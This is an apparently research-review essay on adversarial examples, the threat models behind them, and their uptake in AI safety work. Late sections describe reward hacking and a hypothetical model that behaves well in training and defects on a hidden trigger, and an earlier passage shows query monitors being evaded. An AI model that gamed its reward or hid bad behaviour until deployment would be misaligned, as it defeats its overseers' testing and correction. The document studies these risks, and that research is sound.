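A phishing detector or spam filter usually has more than one line of defence. At Facebook, a spammer must get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before reaching the classifier that looks at the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. But when Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, they found that only 20% had experimented on real machine-learning systems and 63% had used images as test data.

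Documented attacks on real products are few, and researchers carried out most of them. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), two of whose authors had also worked on the stop-sign stickers, discusses four cases. In one, researchers found that the email-security company Proofpoint was including its spam model's scores in the emails it scanned. They sent many emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and designed messages that fooled the copy and then the original. The academic technique of attacking a substitute model thus worked on a commercial product, but the researchers did not have to keep their changes small. The only case involving criminals took place in China, where fraudsters used a deepfake app to turn photographs into moving faces. They fed these to a tax office's face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its camera,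 and used the false identities to issue fake invoices worth $77 million.

### Who can reach the model?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have the access that a white-box attacker needs. The anonymous survey ran between April and July 2023 and had 43 questions, many of them about who could see or change the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Most participants already had models in use.

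Only 4.1% of participants reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs. For black-box attacks, which don't require access to the model itself, the figure rises to 34.6%. But 48.1% said that outsiders could not query the model at all. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with these answers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that fewer than 5% of participants reported. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, may use 5,000 queries per image, and at most a quarter of participants allowed that many.

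The participants were volunteers from social media and online forums, and 70 of them left some questions unanswered. Their answers also cover only the access that a company grants, and leave out employees and anyone who steals the weights. Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six kinds of attack they considered, including adversarial examples, were possible in practice, and that researchers had assumed too capable an attacker. The survey also doesn't cover the size of the change to the input, and an outsider who can submit a picture can usually submit any picture.

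### When a robust model pays

If attacks are rare and robust models make more ordinary mistakes, a company may lose more from the defence than from the attackers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this into a formula. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes mistakes on attacked inputs only as often as on any others. The average cost per input is then

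$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p$$

for the ordinary model and

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

for the robust one. The robust model is cheaper when what it saves on attacked inputs exceeds what it loses on the others:

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, the costs cancel. Multiplying out gives $pA - pz > z - pz$, and so

$$pA > z$$

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Then $pA$ is 0.0095, and the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. Among 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets all 100 attacks wrong, along with 5% of the other 9,900, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy also makes 595 errors.

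The leading network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard labels 93.68% of clean pictures correctly. Whether it meets the condition depends on which network one would use instead. The leaderboard's undefended network reaches 94.78%, so the robust network loses 1.1 points of accuracy and is the better choice once about 1.2% of inputs are attacks. Compared with the best ordinary networks, which reach 99.5%, it loses 5.8 points, and attacks must exceed 5.8% of inputs.

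Even these thresholds are too low, because the leading network gets only 73.71% of attacked pictures right, not 93.68%. The last column of the table uses the measured accuracies under attack. The table's last row comes from Eykholt and colleagues, who trained the same small network with and without attacked pictures and tested both versions with PGD.

| Ordinary model | Robust model | Clean accuracy lost | Break-even share of attacks, Raff's rule | Break-even share, measured accuracy under attack |
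|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard's undefended network, 94.78% | Leaderboard's best, 93.68% | 1.1 points | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Best ordinary networks, 99.5% | Leaderboard's best, 93.68% | 5.8 points | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Small network, 93.07% | Same network, adversarially trained, 82.60% | 10.5 points | 11.2% | 17.5% |

The assumption of equal costs matters more than any of these refinements. Raff and colleagues point out that a bank that wrongly approves an honest customer's loan may get the money back, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an attacker's success costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the 7.3% in the second row falls to less than 0.1%. They also count the extra computation needed to train a robust model, which raises the threshold again. They estimate that this training takes a hundred to a thousand times the usual computation, though Mądry's seven-step training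 takes only about eight times as much.

The formula assumes that the robust model resists every attack, but adversarial training within a norm ball was designed to resist only small perturbations. We should therefore count in $p$ only the inputs that an attacker has perturbed slightly. A large share of all email is spam, but using that share as $p$ would overstate the benefit of a robust filter. In the phishing study, none of the tricks that the researchers counted was clearly a small perturbation.

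Raff and colleagues still recommend considering robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. One of their cases is the antivirus company Cylance. Its customers received the detector with the product, so anybody could take it apart, find strings of text that it associated with harmless programs and paste them into malware. Raff and colleagues saw few ways to prevent this other than a more robust model. They also expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies fix weaknesses that are easier to exploit.

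### Does security require the worst case?

When shown evidence of what attackers usually do, security researchers usually reply that a defence has to withstand future attackers. Carlini and colleagues add a reason to test against strong adversaries even if no criminal ever attacks the system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An adversary who searches for it may find it, and if a strong adversary can't make the system fail, random events are unlikely to. Even Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers who know everything, although companies have to deal with common threats first.

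This is a good argument for assuming a white-box attacker but a poor one for the norm ball, which limits what the attacker can do. Under the standard rules, the attacker has stolen the weights but may not shift the picture sideways by one pixel. A cryptographer who assumes the enemy knows the design doesn't also assume the enemy will send only slightly altered versions of random messages. The argument about chance has the same limit, since the search covers only accidents that fall inside the ball.

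Eykholt and colleagues also object to the white-box assumption, because it leaves the defender no way to respond. They built simple monitors that remember the last 50 queries and raise an alarm when a new one is too similar. These caught most attacks almost at once. But an attacker who inserted more than 35 rounds of harmless queries between the hostile ones succeeded nearly every time, so anyone who knew about the monitor could get around it. They replied that the attacker has to guess the size of the memory and make extra queries, which gives the defender time to react. Monitoring can't help once an attacker has a copy of the model to practise on.

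### "Necessary but not sufficient"

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, conceded that the norm-bounded threat model was "highly limited" and did not match real threats perfectly. They argued that it was still a useful test that any good defence must pass. A model that is robust in the norm ball may still fail against a realistic attacker, but one that isn't will almost certainly fail.

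The reasoning holds if the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded attacker can. A pirate who can alter a video in any way that keeps it watchable can also change each pixel by 8 levels, so a detector that withstands the pirate must withstand these small changes too. But many attackers can't make such changes. The person with the stickers controls a sign, not the pixels in a car's camera, and a malware author can't slightly change every byte of a program without breaking it. According to Evtimov and colleagues, most relevant attackers can't make them either. A system can also be secure when its classifier isn't, if a guard, a teller or a limit on queries stops the attacker.

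Strictly, the condition isn't necessary even for the pirate's kind of attack, because a perfect classifier should change its answer on some of the attacked pictures that Bartoldson's group judged invalid.

Robustness to small changes may also be the wrong place to start, even if it is a necessary condition. A model that withstood every change that preserves a picture's content would withstand nearly all the small ones too. Training against the small ones lowers accuracy on unmodified images, which helps an attacker who submits such images and hopes for an error (the "test set attack"). It also leaves the model open to larger changes. Gilmer and colleagues fooled Mądry's MNIST network by drawing a line across the digits. They concluded that one cannot say whether more robustness to small changes makes a system more or less secure unless one knows the attacker's limits.

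### Ad blockers and cloaked pictures

A few real settings resemble the standard rules. Gilmer's group exempted one line of work on spam from their criticism because it limited the number of changes to a message and gave a realistic reason for the limit. For pictures, the best candidate is an ad blocker that recognises advertisements by their appearance. *AdVersarial* (2018), by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, reports attacks on seven ad detectors, all with a 100% success rate. In one attack, a user posts a slightly altered picture on Facebook, and the blocker removes somebody else's post.

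The publisher of a website chooses which pixels to send and wants the advertisement to look normal. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so the publisher can install a copy and test attacks on it. Vice's *Researchers Defeat Most Powerful Ad Blockers, Declare a New Arms Race* describes the changes to the advertisements as nearly imperceptible and quotes the researchers saying that ad blockers face "the worst possible threat model for visual classifiers". In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, the slides for a 2021 talk, Carlini asked whether there were any real attacks yet. He gave ad blocking a tick for each of his three criteria: new ideas, a real system and a threat model. But he wrote that for malware, "Lp perturbations don't matter".

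Even ad blocking fits the threat model only loosely. Publishers choose their own advertisements, whereas the standard attacker receives a random picture. Publishers can also redesign an advertisement completely, and it does them little harm if a reader notices some odd texture in it. They are therefore content-constrained attackers who sometimes find small changes convenient. Perceptual ad blocking was also only partly in use at the time. Three of the classifiers that Tramèr's group tested were already in use, according to Vice, but *Making In-Browser Perceptual Ad Blocking* (2019) reports that Sentinel, the deep-learning detector from Adblock Plus, was still in development and far too large for practical use.

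Cloaking comes closer to requiring a change that is hard to see. Some people slightly alter their photographs or artworks before posting them, so that an AI model trained on copies will learn something false. Unlike spammers and pirates, they have a reason to keep the change small, because they want other people to see the picture as it was. But they are protecting their own work, and a robust method would benefit the company that trains the model. The attack also targets training, while the standard rules concern a finished classifier.

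The order of moves is also reversed. Someone who cloaks a photograph has to choose the change before posting and can't revise it once others have copied the file, while the company can wait for a better training method. Raff and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2022) as evidence that such attacks on training data are often ineffective.

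## Did solving the toy problem help with anything else?

A threat model that matches no real attacker can still be worth studying if the methods developed for it work on other problems. Goodfellow's group had hoped for this, but Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it had not happened. Researchers built the best defences by training models directly against the attack used to score them, and these defences seemed to give no protection against other kinds of attack.

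The hope is arguably still untested, because nobody has solved the toy problem for photographs. The handwritten digits of MNIST come closer to a fair test. By the time Gilmer's group wrote, many researchers had tried and failed to break Mądry's MNIST network within its L-infinity budget of 0.3.

### Random lines on a robust network

Gilmer and colleagues tested that network against an attacker who only has to keep the digit recognisable. In one attack, they treated every pixel brighter than 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of such a pixel, as the digit, and changed the rest of the picture freely. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The earlier attack, which draws a line across the digit at a random angle, needs no knowledge of the weights or the training data, and it took a median of 6 queries to make the network err.

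Mądry's group had trained the network only against small changes, so they had made no claim about its robustness to lines. A larger ball would not have helped against the background attack, which alters a picture so much that a ball big enough to contain the result would also contain pictures of other digits. A network that gives one answer throughout such a ball must be wrong about some of them.

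Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing defences on changes their designers had not prepared for. Researchers would list families of changes that preserve a picture's content, leave one or more families out of training, and measure accuracy on the ones left out. Such a test can't rule out that a clever attacker would succeed, but its result doesn't depend on how well somebody searched for the worst case.

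### Near and alike

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that the norm ball is not a good stand-in for "looks the same", because some pictures that look like the original fall outside it and some pictures inside it do not. Researchers already knew that a shifted picture can look like the original and fall outside the ball, and Logan Engstrom and colleagues had used slight rotations and shifts to make classifiers call a dog a "cat" and a horse a "truck".

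For the second half, Sharif's group ran a study in which 399 people each labelled 25 pictures, all of one kind. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw pictures attacked in the usual way, with changes meant to fool only the network. A third saw pictures with changes of about the same size that were meant to fool people too. All the attacks targeted Mądry's networks. For the L0 test, a member of the team edited digits by hand in a photo editor while watching the network's answers.

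| Norm and pictures | Size of change | People's accuracy, unaltered | Changes meant to fool the network | Changes meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The two CIFAR-10 budgets are large. An L2 change of 6 is twelve times the limit on the RobustBench leaderboard, and an L-infinity change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues conceded that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people, but added that smaller budgets might also stop the ordinary attacks from working.

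The obvious alternative measures of similarity also fail. One of them, SSIM, compares the structure of two images, and identical images score 1. Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, and the result scored 0.95 against the original. The original with some random noise added scored only 0.87.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a general reason to expect this. A perfect distance measure would place every picture closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Anyone who had such a measure could classify a new picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled example, and would never be wrong. Finding the measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem, so researchers can't make it easier to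 build a perfect classifier by looking for a perfect threat model first.

### Several attackers at once

If robustness within one norm ball is too narrow a goal, a defender might train against several kinds of perturbation at once. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed why this can be difficult even in principle.

Suppose the correct label is either +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.03 times the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is right 95% of the time. It would be right about 99.9% of the time if it instead added up the weak features, because their total averages 300 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100.

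An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can't flip the strong feature, but can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their total negative. An L1 attacker has a budget for the sum of all changes. With a budget of 2, this attacker hardly affects the total but can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features add up to a negative number could therefore be a +1 input after the L-infinity attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack, and a classifier can't distinguish the two. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can get its average error against these two attackers below 50%, the same error as always giving one answer.

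Results are better on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 was 71.0% accurate under that attack. When the attacker could choose between that attack and rotating the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels, using whichever did more damage, accuracy dropped to 8.7%. Training against both attacks raised it to 65.7%. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller change to the pixels, accuracy fell to 56.0%.

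The worst result was on MNIST. Separate networks could resist L1, L2 or L-infinity attacks, but a network trained against all three had a robust accuracy of only about 50%. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. This works very well against an L-infinity attacker, because most pixels in a digit picture are black and the attacker can't raise them past the threshold, but an L1 or L2 attacker can push a single black pixel past it. The threshold also masks the gradient, so the network looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that use no gradients. Gradient masking, which had undermined so many other defences, could therefore arise from adversarial training itself.

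Tramèr and Boneh's networks became more robust to the attacks on their list, but usually scored 5 to 10 points lower than a network trained for one attack. Each attack added to the list also requires more computation, and a defender has to think of the attack first. Daniel Kang and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained against one norm did not resist attacks that used the others. Neither kind of training prepares a network for an adversarial patch, in which the attacker replaces one region of the picture with anything.

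### Models that ignore too much

All these failures are errors of sensitivity, in which the network changes its answer although the picture still shows the same thing. A network can also make the opposite error and keep its answer when the picture now shows something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training against the first error can cause the second.

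One example is a digit classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white. Rounding is a good defence under the L-infinity rules, but it also erases faint strokes. Jacobsen and colleagues show a "1" and a "4" that a person can easily tell apart but that become identical after rounding.

Tramèr, Behrmann and their colleagues, mostly the same team, made such pictures automatically. For each digit, their program searched the training set for a digit with a different label, rotated and shifted that digit to match the original as closely as possible, and then changed the original to look as much like it as the budget allowed. They also made 50 examples by hand and had 40 people label everything. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, people agreed on a new label for 21 of 100 automatic examples. With a budget of 0.4, they agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 automatic examples and 88% of the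 handmade ones.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the pictures that people now labeled differently. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched people's new label 33% of the time, and Mądry's network never did. These percentages come from few pictures, but the team also trained networks with a range of budgets, and those trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. The effect was already visible at budgets below 0.1.

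They also tested a certified network, with a proof that it labels at least 87% of the MNIST test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and the original answer is no longer right for these pictures.

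Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and few borderline cases, so a network can do well using a crude feature. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an "8" in MNIST and hard to change within the budget, but it is a weak sign of handwritten eights in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

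MNIST perturbation budgets are unusually large, so the effect should be weaker for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected the same effect in CIFAR-10 defences built for perturbations of 32/255. When Bartoldson's group tested humans, they found that some perturbed images no longer matched their original labels even at the standard 8/255.

### Patterns that people do not see

Work on the toy problem helped researchers understand neural networks more than it helped them defend the networks. The best-known result came from Mądry's group. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that networks are fragile because they rely on useful patterns that people can't see.

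They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change in the norm ball:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

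Here $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive numbers. A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, robust or not. To find out whether non-robust features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else was of any help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
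2. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked a label at random, say "truck".
3. They changed the picture slightly until the network called it a truck. A person would still see a frog.
4. They stored the changed picture with the label "truck".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Nearly all of this training set looks mislabelled to a person. The new network still labelled 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. It learned to recognise real trucks from frogs labelled as trucks, so the small changes must have contained something that real trucks also have.

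Gabriel Goh pointed out that a little information about visible features might leak into the random labels. In a second version of the experiment, which deals with this problem, Ilyas and colleagues changed the labels according to a fixed rule, so that every frog might become a "truck" and every truck a "ship". A network that learned from what people see would then call the frogs in the test set trucks and get almost everything wrong. The network trained on these labels got 43.7% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

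They also tried the reverse. They altered an unrelated picture until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to a particular picture from another class, such as a frog, and then labeled the altered picture "frog". This was meant to keep only the features that the robust network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was fairly robust, though nobody had attacked it during training. The fragility therefore comes at least partly from the data.

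This also gives a reason attacks carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on similar pictures find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures. The kinds that learned the most from them were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't carry over to other networks and aren't useful for training a new one, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training, whereas the 2019 experiments used only one.

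### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Ilyas and colleagues found the familiar conflict between robustness and accuracy in their own statistical model, but they also described a very similar case without that conflict. In that case, many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training produces a fragile one, but adversarial training produces one that is both accurate and robust.

Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable thus depends on whether the fragile features contain information that the robust ones lack. Nobody knows if they do in photographs, and the leaderboard results fit either answer. Jacobsen and colleagues thought the debate was incomplete and wanted researchers to weigh accuracy against both kinds of error, because a network can gain robustness simply by ignoring more of its input.

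Adversarial training has benefits even when no one is attacking the network. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that robust ImageNet networks, though less accurate on ImageNet, often did better than ordinary ones after further training on a different set of pictures. Robust networks are also easier to interpret, with more internal units that correspond to something a person can name.

### More features than dimensions

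Ilyas and colleagues located the cause in the data. A newer explanation looks at how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of internal values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If any one picture contains only a few features, however, the layer can represent many more than 20 by letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition, and its price is interference. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, a later layer that reads feature $j$ receives

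$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is usually small because most features are absent and the overlaps partly cancel, but an attacker can make the overlaps add up. If 100 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, and the attacker changes each feature by 0.05 in the right direction, the reading for "truck" rises by 0.5 although no truck is present. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's 2014 linear explanation, with features in place of pixels.

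Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training led the networks to represent fewer features, and the average overlap in the ordinary networks was about twice that in the robust ones. Gorton and Lewis offer only an informal explanation for the second effect, that adversarial training penalises the worst interference while ordinary training penalises the average. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) investigates the cause using the same toy network.

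The evidence from a real network, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness reduces it. They also couldn't measure superposition directly, so they trained a second network to rewrite ResNet18's internal values as combinations of a few features. This worked better for more robust versions of ResNet18, which they took as a sign of less superposition. There may be another explanation, though they could think of none.

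If this explanation is right, robustness uses up capacity, which would explain why robust networks lose accuracy and perhaps why Mądry's small networks could not learn at all when trained on adversarial examples. The relabelling experiment would work because changing an image towards "truck" also activates real features that overlap with "truck", and a new network can learn from them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made the prediction more exact. For a small linear network, they used the overlaps between features to calculate the most damaging change to the input, then compared it with the change that PGD found. The two matched at between 0.92 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. Attacks transferred between networks 98% of the time when the networks arranged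 their features alike, and 5% of the time when they arranged them differently. Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the limiting case, in which two networks whose directions differ only by a rotation have exactly the same worst attacks.

Image classifiers with a narrow layer inserted before the output showed the structure the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues still describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause, and say their account adds to explanations based on the data. More than a decade after Szegedy's group found the effect, researchers do not agree on one explanation. But they can now predict some attacks before running them, and they check the predictions with PGD and a norm ball.

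### An unsolved problem or a threat

Gilmer and colleagues had suggested that researchers who wished to keep the norm ball could give a reason other than security, and present the removal of errors within it as a contribution to machine learning. A year later, Catherine Olsson, writing as catherio (2019), made a similar distinction in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models*. She thought adversarial examples were well worth studying but found most of the reasons people gave "overly literal". She valued them as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, a single altered picture is enough to prove the system unsafe, whether or not any criminal would bother to alter one.

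Olsson also thought that people could search for a model's mistakes without intending to. A company that tries thousands of inputs and keeps whichever earns the most clicks may end up selecting the ones its model gets wrong. But such a search would not be restricted to a norm ball.

One reader of her work wondered whether researchers privately agreed with her but wrote about real-world attacks because they thought their papers would be rejected otherwise. If so, that would explain why so many papers mentioned a threat in the introduction and never examined it.

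Carlini has defended the basic research too. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he says that nobody is going to make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, but that this well-known example points to something fundamental about all machine-learning models. In his 2021 slides, however, he wanted researchers to move on to real systems, partly because these would provide better research problems. Someone attacking a content filter doesn't know the network's design or how the company processes a picture before classifying it, and can submit only a limited number of queries. Carlini asked for new assumptions that are true in practice and that few people have studied. He applied the same standard to defences, writing "I care that we learn something new" and that he did not care whether a defence was robust.

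## How did AI safety research take up the threat model?

### An attacker that nobody sent

Gilmer's group looked for criminals who needed imperceptible perturbations and found no convincing case. Some AI safety researchers had a different attacker in mind, an AI system that exploits the mistakes of the network judging its work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed five research problems about accidents, meaning harm caused by a system's poor design. It discusses adversarial examples under one of these, reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes.

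Designers can't write down a rule for every goal, so they may train a neural network to judge whether a robot has met its goal. An unusual input can fool this network as it can fool an image classifier. Even if the network is right about nearly every ordinary room, it might rate some arrangement of rubbish above any clean room, and a robot that repeats whatever raises its score could end up producing that arrangement. Amodei and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a remedy, citing Goodfellow's 2014 paper, but expected it to help with only some kinds of reward hacking. They treated security against malicious outsiders as a separate subject.

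The robot needs no criminal motive, so the objection that a sensible criminal would find an easier attack doesn't apply. But the robot's changes aren't confined to a norm ball, since it can rearrange the whole room.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, soon classified adversaries differently. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents. They distinguished specification problems, where the agent's reward differs from what its designers want, from robustness problems, where the reward is right but the agent may still fail. They classed reward hacking as a specification problem and resisting adversaries as a robustness problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a DeepMind research agenda, included testing and formal verification among five ways to give people grounds to trust an agent.

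DeepMind's robustness group described adversarial examples as software bugs. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. A specification might require that changing each pixel value by up to 2 levels never makes a model classify a sloth as a race car, or that a model's predictions obey the laws of physics. The group called small image perturbations an "excellent testbed" and wanted to move on to specifications that matter directly in the real world.

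Kohli's group had already begun searching for failures in agents that learn by trial and error. On average, some agents navigated simulated mazes as well as people did, but they failed completely in a few surprisingly simple mazes. Random tests almost never produced such a maze, but an adversarial search did. In other tests, a search took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. The group saw this work as part of ordinary engineering. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Kohli by pointing out that builders don't leave a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers".

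### Why a good average is not enough

Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, set out the argument for worst-case training in 2018. Ordinary training and testing measure a system's average performance on inputs like those it has already seen. But a powerful system might do irreversible damage with a single failure, perhaps in a situation that never came up in testing. Its developers therefore have to search for inputs on which it would fail catastrophically and train it on those they find. Christiano cited Goodfellow's work as an example of this approach and certified defences as an example of a second. A third approach was to look inside the network for signs of how it might fail. He thought the difficulty of the worst case was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might prove impossible.

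Evan Hubinger developed the argument in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. He followed Christiano in requiring only that a model always behave acceptably, which allows it to make honest mistakes or do nothing useful.

A simple calculation from the post shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably at all $m$ steps of training, every step has the same unknown chance of failure, and before training we considered every value of that chance equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps of use is then

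$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After a million clean training steps, the chance of a failure in the next million steps is about 50%. Reducing it to 1% requires about 99 clean training steps for every step in use. Hubinger notes that the prior is pessimistic, but the calculation also optimistically assumes that use exactly resembles training.

Searching for failures is better than waiting for them, but Christiano doubted that it would find them all. He imagined that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A thousand times as much searching would then find only about ten more failures, while situations that no developer thought of would keep arising.

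Some inputs can't be found by searching. Hubinger considers a model that behaves well in training in order to be deployed, and waits for a sign that training is over before behaving badly. The sign could be the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factorise the number to write the input that triggers the bad behaviour. If someone later publishes the factors, the model may encounter them after deployment.

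Christiano got around this by letting the adversary describe a situation without producing it. He called such a description a pseudo-input, an example being "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". In Hubinger's version, an overseer estimates how likely the situation is to occur in use and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does, then multiplies the two. If the first chance is 1% and the second is 50%, the model is penalized for a 0.5% chance of disaster. The second estimate is hard because nobody can run the model on an input that doesn't exist. The overseer has to infer it from the model's internals, and Hubinger concluded that the scheme depends on tools for doing so.

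### Formulation, methods and standards of evidence

Others could borrow a formulation, methods and standards of evidence from image researchers. The formulation was the min-max problem over a norm ball, in which every image in the ball is given the label of the image at its centre. The methods included gradient attacks, adversarial training and proofs. Image researchers had also learned from many broken defences to demand a stated threat model and an attack designed to defeat the particular defence, and to be suspicious of any attack that failed.

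Christiano and Hubinger kept training against a worst case but dropped the norm ball, because no known distance separates a harmless plan from a catastrophic one. Kohli's group adopted worst-case training, the norm ball and the standards of evidence, and emphasized the standards most. They warned that weak tests of agents would be as misleading as weak attacks on image classifiers had been.

Other safety researchers also adopted the image researchers' open questions. *AI safety* (2020), a survey of the field, gave adversarial robustness its own heading alongside safe exploration and distributional shift. It asked why adversarial examples exist and why they carry over between models.

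In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt (2021) put robustness first among four areas, ahead of monitoring, alignment and the wider risks of how people handle AI systems. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. *Unsolved Problems* accepts that simplified problems help research, but says that "researchers may wish to avoid focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification". It gives malware and copyright filters as examples, as Gilmer's group had.

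They asked for work on attacks that people can see and attacks the defender hasn't anticipated. They also suggested defences that the standard rules leave out, such as limiting an attacker's queries, comparing the views from a car's cameras, or letting a defence adapt while in use. They hoped that systems built to resist an adversary would also cope better with rare accidents. But they also listed better losses, network designs and certificates for adversarial robustness as research directions, so researchers already working on the leaderboard could cite the agenda as a reason to continue.

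### Stories without injuries

In 2022, Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, tried worst-case training without a norm ball, a project Christiano had proposed. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on it, explained its purpose in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Following Christiano, he divided alignment into two problems. The first is that people may be unable to tell whether an action was good. The second, which Redwood worked on, is that a single bad action may be a catastrophe even if people could have recognised it as bad.

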